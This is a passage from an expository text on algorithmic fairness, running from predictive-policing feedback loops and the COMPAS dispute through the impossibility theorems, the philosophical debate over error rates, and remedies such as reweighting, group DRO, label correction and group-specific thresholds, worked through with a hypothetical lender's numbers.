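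*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using Baltimore's crime records. It compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. In six of eight settings, PredPol had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in policing relative to crime. But under PredPol, inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings, compared with six under one version of hot-spot policing and three under the other.

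Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Some gaps narrowed for a time as the pattern of crime changed, whereas the drift in the urn was steady. The simulation treats recorded crimes as a complete list and assumes that residents of every neighbourhood report the same share of crimes. Semsar and colleagues describe earlier work on Bogotá in which forecasts based on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

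Simulations show that feedback loops can arise under plausible conditions, but none of these studies followed a real deployment long enough to observe one developing.

### Paying for the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to accept a random sample of the people the system would refuse. Ensign and colleagues note that if a city chose its officer's district at random each day, its records would come to reflect the true crime rates. The lender could similarly accept a random one in 20 of the 700 group B renters whom its officers refused. Of these 35 extra loans, about 13 would default. Each borrower represents 20 refused applicants, so the 13 defaults represent 260. Adding the 30 defaults among the 300 accepted renters gives 290 in 1,000, the true rate of 29%.

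If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the 35 loans together lose as much as 17 repaid loans earn. The estimated default rate among refused renters also has a margin of error of about 16 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 360 loans and cost ten times as much. If the officers recorded their impressions, the lender might find that group B's middling applicants are profitable, but only about 15 of the 35 loans would go to them, which is too few to be sure.

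Default also harms borrowers, leaving them with debt and a damaged credit record. In a court, releasing defendants at random could endanger other people. Restricting the random choices to people just above the risk threshold reduces these harms but provides little information about people with much higher scores.

A cheaper option is to find out how refused applicants handled other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did in their mortgage study. But repaying a credit card is only a proxy for repaying a mortgage, and people whom every lender refuses have no such record. Random acceptance can include these people, but not those who don't apply because they expect to be refused.

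## Why common measures of fairness cannot all hold at once

Even if the lender fixed every fault described so far, so that its files covered the right people and every label was correct, its system could still fail a reasonable test of fairness. When two groups have different base rates, only a perfect predictor can pass all the common tests at once. Researchers proved this while journalists and a software company were arguing about COMPAS, the program that scored the defendants whose records were used in several of the experiments above.

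### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. Its reporters counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The rates below come from the counts in its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

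| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The positive outcome here is rearrest, which is bad for the defendant. A false positive is a person who scored 5 or more but was not arrested again. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have scored 5 or more. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have scored below 5. In May 2016, ProPublica called the program biased against Black people.

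Northpointe, which made COMPAS and is now called Equivant, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be rearrested, and a score of 5 or more meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Police rearrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants, particularly those whom the program wrongly classed as future criminals. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, observes that the two sides disagreed about how to measure bias, not about the facts or the data.

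### An equation that ties the rates together

The false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value (FPR, FNR and PPV) are not free to vary independently. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. Np people have the predicted outcome, and the system flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them correctly.
2. If PPV is 60%, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV.
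3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by N(1 − p), the number of people without the outcome.

N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017) used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the COMPAS figures. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups. Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates do, unless the system makes no wrong flags or no correct ones.

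The lender's system has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in group A, where 20% of borrowers default. Its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%. If the system has the same PPV and FNR in group B, where 30% default, the false positive rate is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 17%. These are the counts:

| Group B | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 580 | 700 |
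| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

In both groups, 40% of the people the lender refuses would have repaid. But the lender refuses about 17% of the people in group B who would have repaid (120 of 700), compared with 10% in group A. This rate is higher in group B because the lender refuses a larger share of the group, which produces more mistaken refusals, and because fewer people in the group would repay.

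The lender can choose which of the three rates differs between the groups. With group A's figures held fixed, group B's could be any of these:

| Rates the lender keeps equal | FNR, group B | FPR, group B | PPV, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 40% | 17% | 60% |
| PPV and FPR | 65% | 10% | 60% |
| FNR and FPR | 40% | 10% | 72% |

If PPV and FPR are kept equal, the system misses 195 of group B's 300 defaulters instead of 120. The equal error rates in the last row require a more accurate system for group B, one that catches the same 180 defaulters but refuses 70 repayers instead of 120. A lender without such a system could equalize the error rates only by making worse decisions about group A. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would raise Black defendants' false negative rate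 from 28% to around 70%.

Changing the threshold for everyone does not close the gap in error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold was too low and preferred to count only scores above 7 as high risk, but Chouldechova found large gaps there too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation with base rates of 50% and 30% in which the gap did not close at any threshold.

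### The conflict in the scores themselves

The lender might hope to avoid the problem by reporting risk scores and leaving the threshold to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the scores have a conflict of their own. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: a score of 30% means a 30% risk in either group.
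- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs little more than two lines of algebra. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate. Call the average score of repayers x and the average score of defaulters y. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups, so:

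- Group A: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2
- Group B: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every repayer has a score of 0 and every defaulter a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions.

To illustrate the usual case, suppose the lender uses only two scores in each group. Flagged people are scored at the default rate among flagged people in their group, and everyone else at the default rate among the rest. The two scores are 60% and 10% in group A, and 60% and 17% in group B. These scores are calibrated, but the average score of people who repay is 15% in group A and 24% in group B, and the average score of people who default is 40% in group A and 43% in group B.

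COMPAS's predictions were far from perfect, so the theorem's exception for perfect prediction did not apply. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the one who reoffended sooner had the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorem also applies to human judgement. If loan officers estimate each applicant's risk in their heads, their estimates must violate one of the three conditions too.

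Equal average scores for whole groups conflict with calibration even more directly, since calibrated scores must average to each group's default rate, 20% in group A and 30% in group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also proves that, when base rates differ, removing group information from the features overall and within each outcome class removes everything that predicts the outcome. To see why with a single feature, suppose that in both groups a share d of defaulters and a share r of repayers have a second job. The overall shares are then 0.2d + 0.8r in group A and 0.3d + 0.7r in group B. These are equal only if d equals r, in which case having a second job does not help predict default.

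### How large the conflict has to be

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the result, which matters because few people would object to false positive rates of 10.0% and 10.1%. If all three conditions hold to within a small error, then either prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal, and "nearly" becomes stricter as the permitted error shrinks towards zero. No method can therefore satisfy all three conditions almost exactly when prediction is well short of perfect and base rates clearly differ. The result does not establish how much a lender can achieve if it tolerates gaps of, say, five percentage points.

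Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact relation between the sizes of the violations. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (B's share of defaulters − B's share of repayers)

Imbalance is a weighted sum of two differences between the groups' average scores, one among repayers and one among defaulters. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the two groups' actual default rates at each score. The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented.

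The mean squared error of the lender's two-value scores is 0.125. Group B makes up 14.3% of defaulters and 8.9% of repayers, a difference of 0.054, so the right-hand side is 0.125 × 0.054, or 0.0068. Because the scores are calibrated in each group, imbalance must account for the whole amount. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the gap between repayers' average scores, which are 15% in one group and 24% in the other.

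A correction that leaves the squared error unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of violation for another, and a correction that makes the scores less accurate increases the total violation. Elzayn and Goldin found on benchmark datasets that many fairness corrections mostly exchanged one violation for another. Better features, such as rent payments that might supplement a thin credit file, reduce the squared error and therefore the total. This is the most useful of the recent results because it gives the lender an alternative to choosing which fairness measure to violate. However, a small total does not guarantee small gaps, because a gap that favours group B can cancel one that harms it.

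The relation takes this form for yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin also construct an example with a numerical outcome in which the groups' averages differ and an imperfect predictor still satisfies both calibration and balance. The impossibility would therefore not necessarily apply to a lender that predicted the amount it would lose on each loan.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked how much room there is to satisfy several fairness measures at once if groups may differ on each by a fixed tolerance. The lender's case shows why there can be a reasonable amount. If the lender approves the 30 flagged people in group B with the lowest scores, whose risk of default is about 30%, it lends to 21 more repayers and 9 more defaulters.

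| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 63% |

Every gap is now below five points. A default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, so the 30 loans together lose only as much as six repaid loans earn. The lender has to use a slightly higher threshold for group B to get these results.

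Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of rates that the equation permits at each tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations even when base rates differed by almost 20 points, and more when the base rates were near 50% or the system had a high PPV. Their count includes combinations that no real system could reach with the available features.

Their test on five datasets has a similar limit. For each dataset, they searched for a list of people to select, with 30% of the selections wrong, that kept all three rates approximately equal across groups. The search used the recorded outcomes, so it could show that a suitable list existed but not that a model could find it in advance. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men had the predicted outcome, a suitable list existed at every length. There was none in data from a German-language exam in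 Ukraine, where the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. There was also none for another Ukrainian exam with rates of only 4% and 11%, which suggests that a small difference in percentage points can still be an obstacle when the outcome is rare. Dividing people by both race and sex tends to widen the differences between base rates, which makes a suitable list less likely to exist.

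A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. After the lender's adjustment, a repayer in group B is still 1.4 times as likely to be refused as one in group A.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decisions

The theorems apply to one output at a time, either a score or a decision. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) noted in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a lender could require calibrated scores and equal error rates in its decisions.

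A crude version works like this. The lender approves a random 6% or so of the group A applicants whom it would have refused, and refuses a random 9% or so of those whom it would have approved. Its false negative rate for group A stays at 40%, and its false positive rate rises from 10% to about 17%, the same as group B's. It then gives everyone in each group one of two scores, equal to the default rates that result:

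| | Score of people it refuses | Score of people it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 47% | 11% |
| Group B | 60% | 17% |

The scores are calibrated in each group. Applying the usual 25% threshold to them produces the intended decisions and equal error rates. Positive predictive values differ, at 47% and 60%, so Chouldechova's equation still holds. However, the lender refuses about 510 more people in group A who would have repaid, and nobody in group B gains.

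Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar prove when calibrated scores can also give equal error rates, and they give a procedure for finding the most accurate such scores, which usually involves changing some scores at random. Applied to COMPAS, the procedure removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They also used it on an American household survey, with answers to more than 1,800 questions, to predict who would manage to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. In this test they required only equal true positive rates, where the positive outcome, paying the bills, is good for the person.

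| Scores | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate | 80% | 66% | 0.517 |
| All features, equal true positive rates | 73% | 73% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60% | 52% | 0.591 |

Leaving out sensitive features was worse for both groups and for the lender than using all the features and equalising the rates. However, the equal rates came partly from refusing more people in the more educated group who would have repaid.

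Raghavan points out that the method assumes the decision-maker only applies a threshold to the score. A loan officer who also reads the file could tell that some group A applicants with a score of 47% are safe, and would want to approve them. A lender more concerned about equal predictive values could instead achieve them with the method in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. If the scores are off by at most two points, the predictive values differ by at most four.

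Another way to avoid the conflict is to let the system decide only some cases. Homeowners in the two groups have the same default rate, so the lender could use the system for homeowners and have its officers decide the other cases. Raghavan explains that all three conditions can then hold for the system's own decisions. But the lender as a whole still judges two groups with different base rates, so the conflict returns when the officers' decisions are included.

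*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to the decision rule, a designer can choose one that gives groups equal error rates and equal predictive values, even if the groups face different costs. By Chouldechova's equation, this can happen only if the groups end up with the same base rate. That is conceivable where people control the outcome, but no lending rule would prevent the many defaults caused by job loss or illness.

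### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long holds that false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness, so it does not matter if a system fails on that measure. Long imagines a teacher grading papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

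| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that received a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 whose A paper received a B complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as a student in section 1. Long answers that he has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have applied the same standard to the same paper, and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, then nobody can complain that it treats them unfairly as a member of a group.

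The argument depends on how we define the student's risk. If his paper deserves an A, its chance of getting a B is 40% in his section and 10% in the other. But Long measures the risk by what the teacher can see. By that definition, Long is right that changing sections would not help, since the same paper would get the same grade in either section. The rates must differ because the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers. In lending, though, if people in group B who would repay look risky because their credit files are thin, as Blattner and Nelson found for many minority mortgage applicants, they can reasonably complain about the information the lender uses, even if its threshold is fair.

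Long also argues that equalising false positive rates with calibrated scores would require the lender to refuse some people in group A while lending to people in group B with the same risk. In Broward County this would favour Black defendants. But if the county used the scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a Black defendant to have a higher score than a white defendant to receive it. Long concludes that the thresholds under this standard depend on base rates and not on people's interests. If detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, that could justify a higher threshold for detaining them, whatever the base rates were.

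The philosopher Brian Hedden made a broader case in 2021 with a thought experiment about coins. People in two rooms each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses only that chance. Half the coins in the first room and a fifth in the second have an 80% chance of landing heads, and the rest have a 20% chance. Suppose the predictor forecasts heads only for the 80% coins. Among people whose coins land tails, it wrongly forecasts heads for 20% in the first room and 6% in the second, yet its forecasts do not seem unfair to anyone. With a wider range of coins, the predictive values would differ between the rooms as well. Hedden concluded that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

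In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) find this kind of thought experiment very persuasive as an argument that fairness does not always require equal error rates. It is less persuasive as a guide to credit scoring, because the chance of heads is a property of the coin itself and the predictor knows it exactly. A borrower's score is an average over people with similar files, and someone at the lender decided what those files contain.

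The best case for comparing error rates rests on that difference. Scores can be calibrated even when they use very little information. In the earlier example, a lender knows only each applicant's group. Its scores of 20% for group A and 30% for group B are perfectly calibrated, yet it refuses every repayer in group B and none in group A. The false positive rates, 100% for group B and 0% for group A, reveal this problem, but a calibration test does not. Long agrees that calibration is not enough, and that people can object to a procedure that exposes them to more risk of error than necessary.

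Error rates also show which group is harmed more by the system's uncertainty. If a higher-risk score adds a year to a sentence, Chouldechova's formula for the average penalty implies that Black defendants who do not reoffend serve about 2.6 months more than white defendants who do not, a difference they have done nothing to deserve. Long criminal records do not fully explain it. Among people in Broward County with no new arrest, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

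In Loi and Heitz's summary, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects to weighing wrongful punishment against wrongly letting someone off differently depending on the person's group. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and missed 532 Black reoffenders, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. For white defendants the numbers were 349 and 461, or about 0.8 to 1. Long could reply that a single threshold gives the two mistakes the same weight for everyone, and that the ratios differ because more Black defendants had scores above it. This reply seems right about the decision rule, but it leaves open whether a county should accept the resulting distribution of mistakes, especially since, as Long himself notes, each further wrongful detention may do more harm in a community that already has many.

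Loi and Heitz argue that the right measure depends on how people use the scores. They count a practice as discriminatory if, among other things, it makes members of one social group worse off than members of another. In their first example, Ann and Bob use film recommendations with scores meant to show how likely they are to enjoy each film. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Both watch a film if its score is above 50%, and because Bob's scores are miscalibrated, he wastes more evenings on films he doesn't enjoy. Equal error rates would not protect him, because men and women could receive the same number of bad recommendations, with men's concentrated on films they had a 10% chance of enjoying and women's on films they had a 40% chance of enjoying.

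In their other example, a judge sees only a label of "high" or "low" risk and keeps high-risk prisoners in jail. Loi and Heitz assume that this harms only prisoners who would not have reoffended. Equal error rates then mean that such prisoners suffer the same average harm in each group, even if men and women labelled "high risk" reoffend at different rates. This result depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend, because equal false positive rates do not produce equal harm across whole groups. If the lender refused 10% of repayers in each group, it would wrongly refuse 8% of all applicants in group A and 7% in group B.

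*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly favours different measures for different decisions. It favours equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive imprisons someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. For a screening test that leads to a second look, it suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most. Long would reject the advice on detention. Given these arguments, a gap in error rates is a good reason to examine the information a system uses and the harm its mistakes cause, but does not by itself prove that the system is unfair.

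### What the records contribute

Neither theorem depends on the number of files or on how the labels arose, so a lender with ten million correctly labelled files faces the same conflict as one with 10,000. But both theorems use base rates, and the lender knows only the base rates in its records. If false labels have raised group B's recorded default rate from 30% to 37%, a system with a measured PPV of 60% and a measured FNR of 40% will have a measured false positive rate of 23% in group B instead of 17%. Almost half of the apparent gap in false positive rates between groups A and B comes from the false labels.

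Selection can make measures of fairness seem to conflict when they do not. The two groups of renters were equally risky, but because the officers applied uneven standards, the default rates in the files were 15% for group A and 10% for group B. An analyst who had only those files would conclude that the base rates differed and that some unfairness was unavoidable.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake had left too large a share of reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year COMPAS dataset, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Positive predictive value depends on the mix of outcomes, and it falls from 61% to about 52% when the base rate is corrected and the error rates are kept the same. The correction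 therefore affects ProPublica's main finding, which was about error rates, less than it affects the exact predictive values in the reply to that finding.

Using arrests as labels is a deeper problem. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, the recorded base rates will differ by more or less than the true ones. In an extreme case, if the police had rearrested 80% of Black reoffenders and 61% of white reoffenders, the recorded rates of 51% and 39% would both correspond to a true rate of 64%. The theorems would then no longer rule out equal treatment by every measure. Nobody has the data to establish how far the real figures are from these.

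Long accepts that COMPAS may be miscalibrated as a measure of crime. Correcting this would mean adjusting each group's scores for the crimes that arrests miss or overstate. The adjustment could narrow the gap in false positive rates, but it could also widen the gap if arrests exaggerate offending most in a group with a low recorded base rate.

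## Correcting the data, the training or the thresholds

Depending on the fault, a lender that suspects its records are biased can change the records, change how they are weighted in training, or keep the scores and change the approval thresholds.

| Remedy | Fault it can repair | What the lender must know |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more cases | Too few cases | Correct labels for the new cases |
| Reweight the groups | Wrong mix of groups | Each group's share of future applicants |
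| Train for the worst-served group | A simple formula fitted mostly to the larger group | How much of each group's error is avoidable |
| Correct the labels or change the target | Wrong labels | A second source of information |
| Set thresholds by group | Scores too high or too low for a whole group | Each applicant's group, and the size of the shift or a rule that reveals it |

Collecting more cases helps when the error comes from chance. With only 50 self-employed borrowers from group B, the lender could expect a recorded default rate between 17% and 43%. Adding 150 more narrows the range to between 24% and 36%, but does not correct false labels.

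### Changing the weights

Reweighting changes the mix without collecting anything. The lender multiplies each borrower's error by a weight that depends on the borrower's group:

w_g = group's share of the people the system will judge / group's share of the files

Group B makes up 10% of the files. If it will make up 40% of applicants in a new region, each of its files gets a weight of 40/10, or 4, and each of group A's gets 60/90, or 0.67. The 9,000 files from group A then count as 6,000, and the 1,000 from group B count as 4,000. The 10,000 weighted files estimate the region's overall default rate only about as precisely as 4,500 files drawn from the region itself would.

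Weights, like a change in the mix of files, affect the scores only if the formula is too simple to fit each group separately. Weighting also relies on the group B borrowers in the files resembling the applicants they represent.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, requires no forecast of who will apply. It looks for the formula whose error in the worst-served group is as small as possible, by repeating three steps:

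1. Measure the average error in each group.
2. Increase the weight of the group with the larger error.
3. Adjust the formula to reduce the weighted error.

The earlier example in which a second job signals risk in group A and safety in group B shows the drawbacks of each method. The formula can use only the second job as input, and the errors below are squared errors.

| Training method | Score with second job | Score without | Error, group A | Error, group B |
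|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29% | 13% | 0.151 | 0.241 |
| Reweighted for the new region | 26% | 22% | 0.158 | 0.218 |
| Group DRO | 20% | 40% | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Reweighting improves group B's scores but changes no decision at a threshold of 25%. Group DRO reverses every decision, so the lender now treats group B correctly but lends to people in group A with a 30% risk and refuses those with a 10% risk. Group DRO does this because group B's outcomes are harder to predict. Even the best possible scores would have an error of 0.20 in group B, compared with 0.15 in group A, so group DRO keeps shifting weight to group B until group A's error is just as high.

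Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model to reduce the error of whichever group has the highest error, even if that error can't be reduced further. Comparing each group's error with its lowest achievable error would avoid this, but nobody knows the lowest achievable error. If a large neural network fits every training label, both groups' training errors are near zero and group DRO has no gap to act on. Group DRO also counts disagreement with a false label as an error, so it can make a model learn false labels more thoroughly.

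In tests by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting the data helped less than using a better mix of real cases. Zhioua and colleagues found that balancing a small Dutch sample widened most of the gaps they measured.

### Correcting labels and moving thresholds

If the lender knows how often its staff make each kind of labelling mistake, it can undo the effect on average:

recorded risk = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) × true risk

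Here e₀ is the share of repayers whom staff record as defaulters, and e₁ is the share of defaulters whom they record as repayers. In group B, e₀ is 10% and e₁ is zero, so a recorded risk of 28% corresponds to a true risk of (0.28 − 0.10)/0.90, or 20%. If the labels were accurate, the same correction would lower a real 28% risk to 20%, and the lender would approve someone it should refuse.

The lender therefore has to measure the mistakes. Its staff wrongly record some repayments as defaults but not the reverse, so a reviewer who rechecks the 370 recorded defaults in group B will find all 70 false ones. Checking a sample of the 630 recorded repayments would confirm that few of them were actually defaults. If the label accurately records the wrong quantity, as it did when medical costs were used to measure illness, rechecking won't help and the developer has to choose another target.

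Changing the threshold can have the same effect as correcting the labels. If one in ten repayers in group B is mislabelled at random as a defaulter, a true risk of 25% appears as 32.5%. If the lender keeps the faulty scores but raises group B's threshold from 25% to 32.5%, it makes the same decisions it would have made with correct labels.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a general way to choose such thresholds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A lender, for example, calculates what share of repayers in each group would get a loan at every possible threshold. It then picks the least costly pair of thresholds that gives the two groups equal shares. The model needs no retraining, but the lender has to know each applicant's group.

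### How a fairness rule can undo false labels

This method takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it might seem useless when they are wrong. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that it can nevertheless lead to the right decisions. Under certain conditions, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the biased files while giving both groups equal true positive rates is also the most accurate rule for the true outcomes. They assume that:

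- Group A's files are correct.
- The most accurate rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong about the same share, η, of each. These mistakes are spread evenly over people with different features. The groups therefore have equal base rates.
- In group B, every repayer has the same chance of being in the files, β₊, and every defaulter has the same chance, β₋. Each repayer in the files has the same chance, ν, of a false label.
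- The rule can treat the groups differently, both kinds of mistake cost the same, and the data are unlimited.

A second lender meets these conditions apart from the limited data. It has 3,000 files from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, half the borrowers have strong files, and 80% of them repay. The other half have weak files, and 20% of them repay. The records include every borrower, but staff recorded half of group B's repayers as defaulters. Among group B's 500 strong files, the records show 200 repayments and 300 defaults.

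| Rule | True positive rate in the files, A and B | Mistakes according to the files | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to strong files in both groups | 80% and 80% | 950 | 800 |
| Lend only to strong files in group A | 80% and 0% | 850 | 1,100 |
| Lend to nobody | 0% and 0% | 1,750 | 2,000 |
| Lend to everyone | 100% and 100% | 2,250 | 2,000 |

Ordinary training would produce a rule that refuses everyone in group B, because that rule makes the fewest mistakes according to the files. If true positive rates must be equal, the lender can refuse all of group B only by also refusing all of group A, which would add many mistakes. The rule with the fewest mistakes is then to lend to applicants with strong files in both groups.

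The right rule passes the fairness test because the false labels fell on repayers at random. They removed half the recorded repayers with strong files and half of those with weak files, so the true positive rate stayed at 80%. Blum and Stangl also show that any other rule with equal rates does no better on the biased files than some mixture of the right rule with lending to nobody or to everyone. It is therefore enough for the right rule to beat those two extremes. If r is group B's share of the people before any go missing, that requires:

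(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one-third, both inequalities hold however much data is missing or false, unless one outcome is lost entirely. That guarantee relies heavily on unlimited data. If staff mislabelled 99% of group B's 500 repayers, the lender would have to estimate a true positive rate from five people.

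Blum and Stangl compared several remedies under the same faults. "Yes" means that the remedy can recover the best rule. The two fairness rules can do so only if the inequalities hold.

| Remedy | Some repayers missing | Some repayers mislabelled | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal true positive and false positive rates | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting group B's repayers | Yes | Yes | No |

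A false positive here is a defaulter who gets a loan. In the second lender's records, the right rule appears to approve 20% of defaulters in group A but 40% in group B, because many people recorded as defaulters in group B are actually repayers with strong files. Requiring equal false positive rates would therefore exclude this rule.

The reweighting in this comparison changes the balance of outcomes within group B. The recorded repayment rate is 25% for group B and 50% for group A. Counting each recorded repayer in group B three times makes the rates equal. Group B's strong files then count as 600 repayments and 300 defaults, so the trained model approves them.

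Two faults in the data can cancel out in a group's recorded repayment rate, so that this method corrects neither. Suppose that 200 of 800 people in a group would repay, and that their features identify them perfectly. If 400 of the 600 defaulters are missing from the records and staff mislabel 100 of the 200 repayers as defaulters, the files show 100 repayments among 400 people, which is still 25%. If group A's rate is also 25%, every weight is 1. But half of the people with a repayer's features are recorded as defaulters, and a few more false labels would lead the model to refuse the whole group.

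Blum and Stangl also dismiss equal approval rates, but in their worked counterexample, repayers are missing from the data. For the second lender, whose data is faulty only because of false labels, equal approval rates would also have led to the right rule. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions under which this remedy works, and the second lender's case meets them.

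### Where the result stops

Sharma and Deshpande also give a more general explanation of the theorem. If a person in group B has a true chance q of repaying, the chance recorded in the biased data is:

(1 − ν)q / [q + (β₋/β₊)(1 − q)]

This always rises with q, so the faults change the scores but keep everyone in group B in the right order, and a suitable threshold can correct for them. The most accurate rule with equal true positive rates sets a separate threshold for each group, and under Blum and Stangl's conditions these thresholds select the right people.

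The original theorem assumes that everyone is either a fairly good or a fairly bad prospect, with nobody's chance of repaying near 50%. Sharma and Deshpande let the uncertainty vary between people, but keep it below a fixed limit. Their guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the data, but covers only people whose chance of repaying is far enough from 50%. If the limit is 20%, it excludes everyone with a chance between 20% and 80%, the borderline cases for whom the choice of threshold matters most. They prove another version for restricted sets of rules, such as simple formulas. In that version, the best rule must remain the best after small changes in the data, and repayers and defaulters must be missing from the data at almost the same rate.

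They also conclude that recovery eventually fails if the same faults affect the data repeatedly. This is hard to reconcile with the original theorem, because several rounds of random losses and false labels add up to one larger round, which the theorem covers if group B is small enough. In practice, the lender would probably run out of recorded repayers first.

The assumption that errors are random is the most doubtful. Suppose the second lender's staff again mislabelled 250 repayers in group B, but all 250 had strong files. The right rule would then have a recorded true positive rate of 60% in group B and 80% in group A. The fairness rule would exclude the right rule, and the lender would have to approve some of group B's weak files or refuse some of group A's strong ones. Kallus and Zhou's example failed for a similar reason, because the repayers missing from the files were the ones with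 the lowest scores. Sharma and Deshpande themselves call such models of bias too simple to represent real bias accurately.

### Finding out which fault is present

The original lender cannot choose a remedy from its files alone. The files show default rates of 20% in group A and 30% in group B, but several different histories could have produced those rates.

| What happened in group B | True default rate | Recorded risk of someone whose true risk is 25% |
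|---|---|---|
| The records are correct | 30% | 25% |
| Staff mislabelled one in eight repayers | 20% | 34% |
| 42% of repayers are missing | 20% | 36% |

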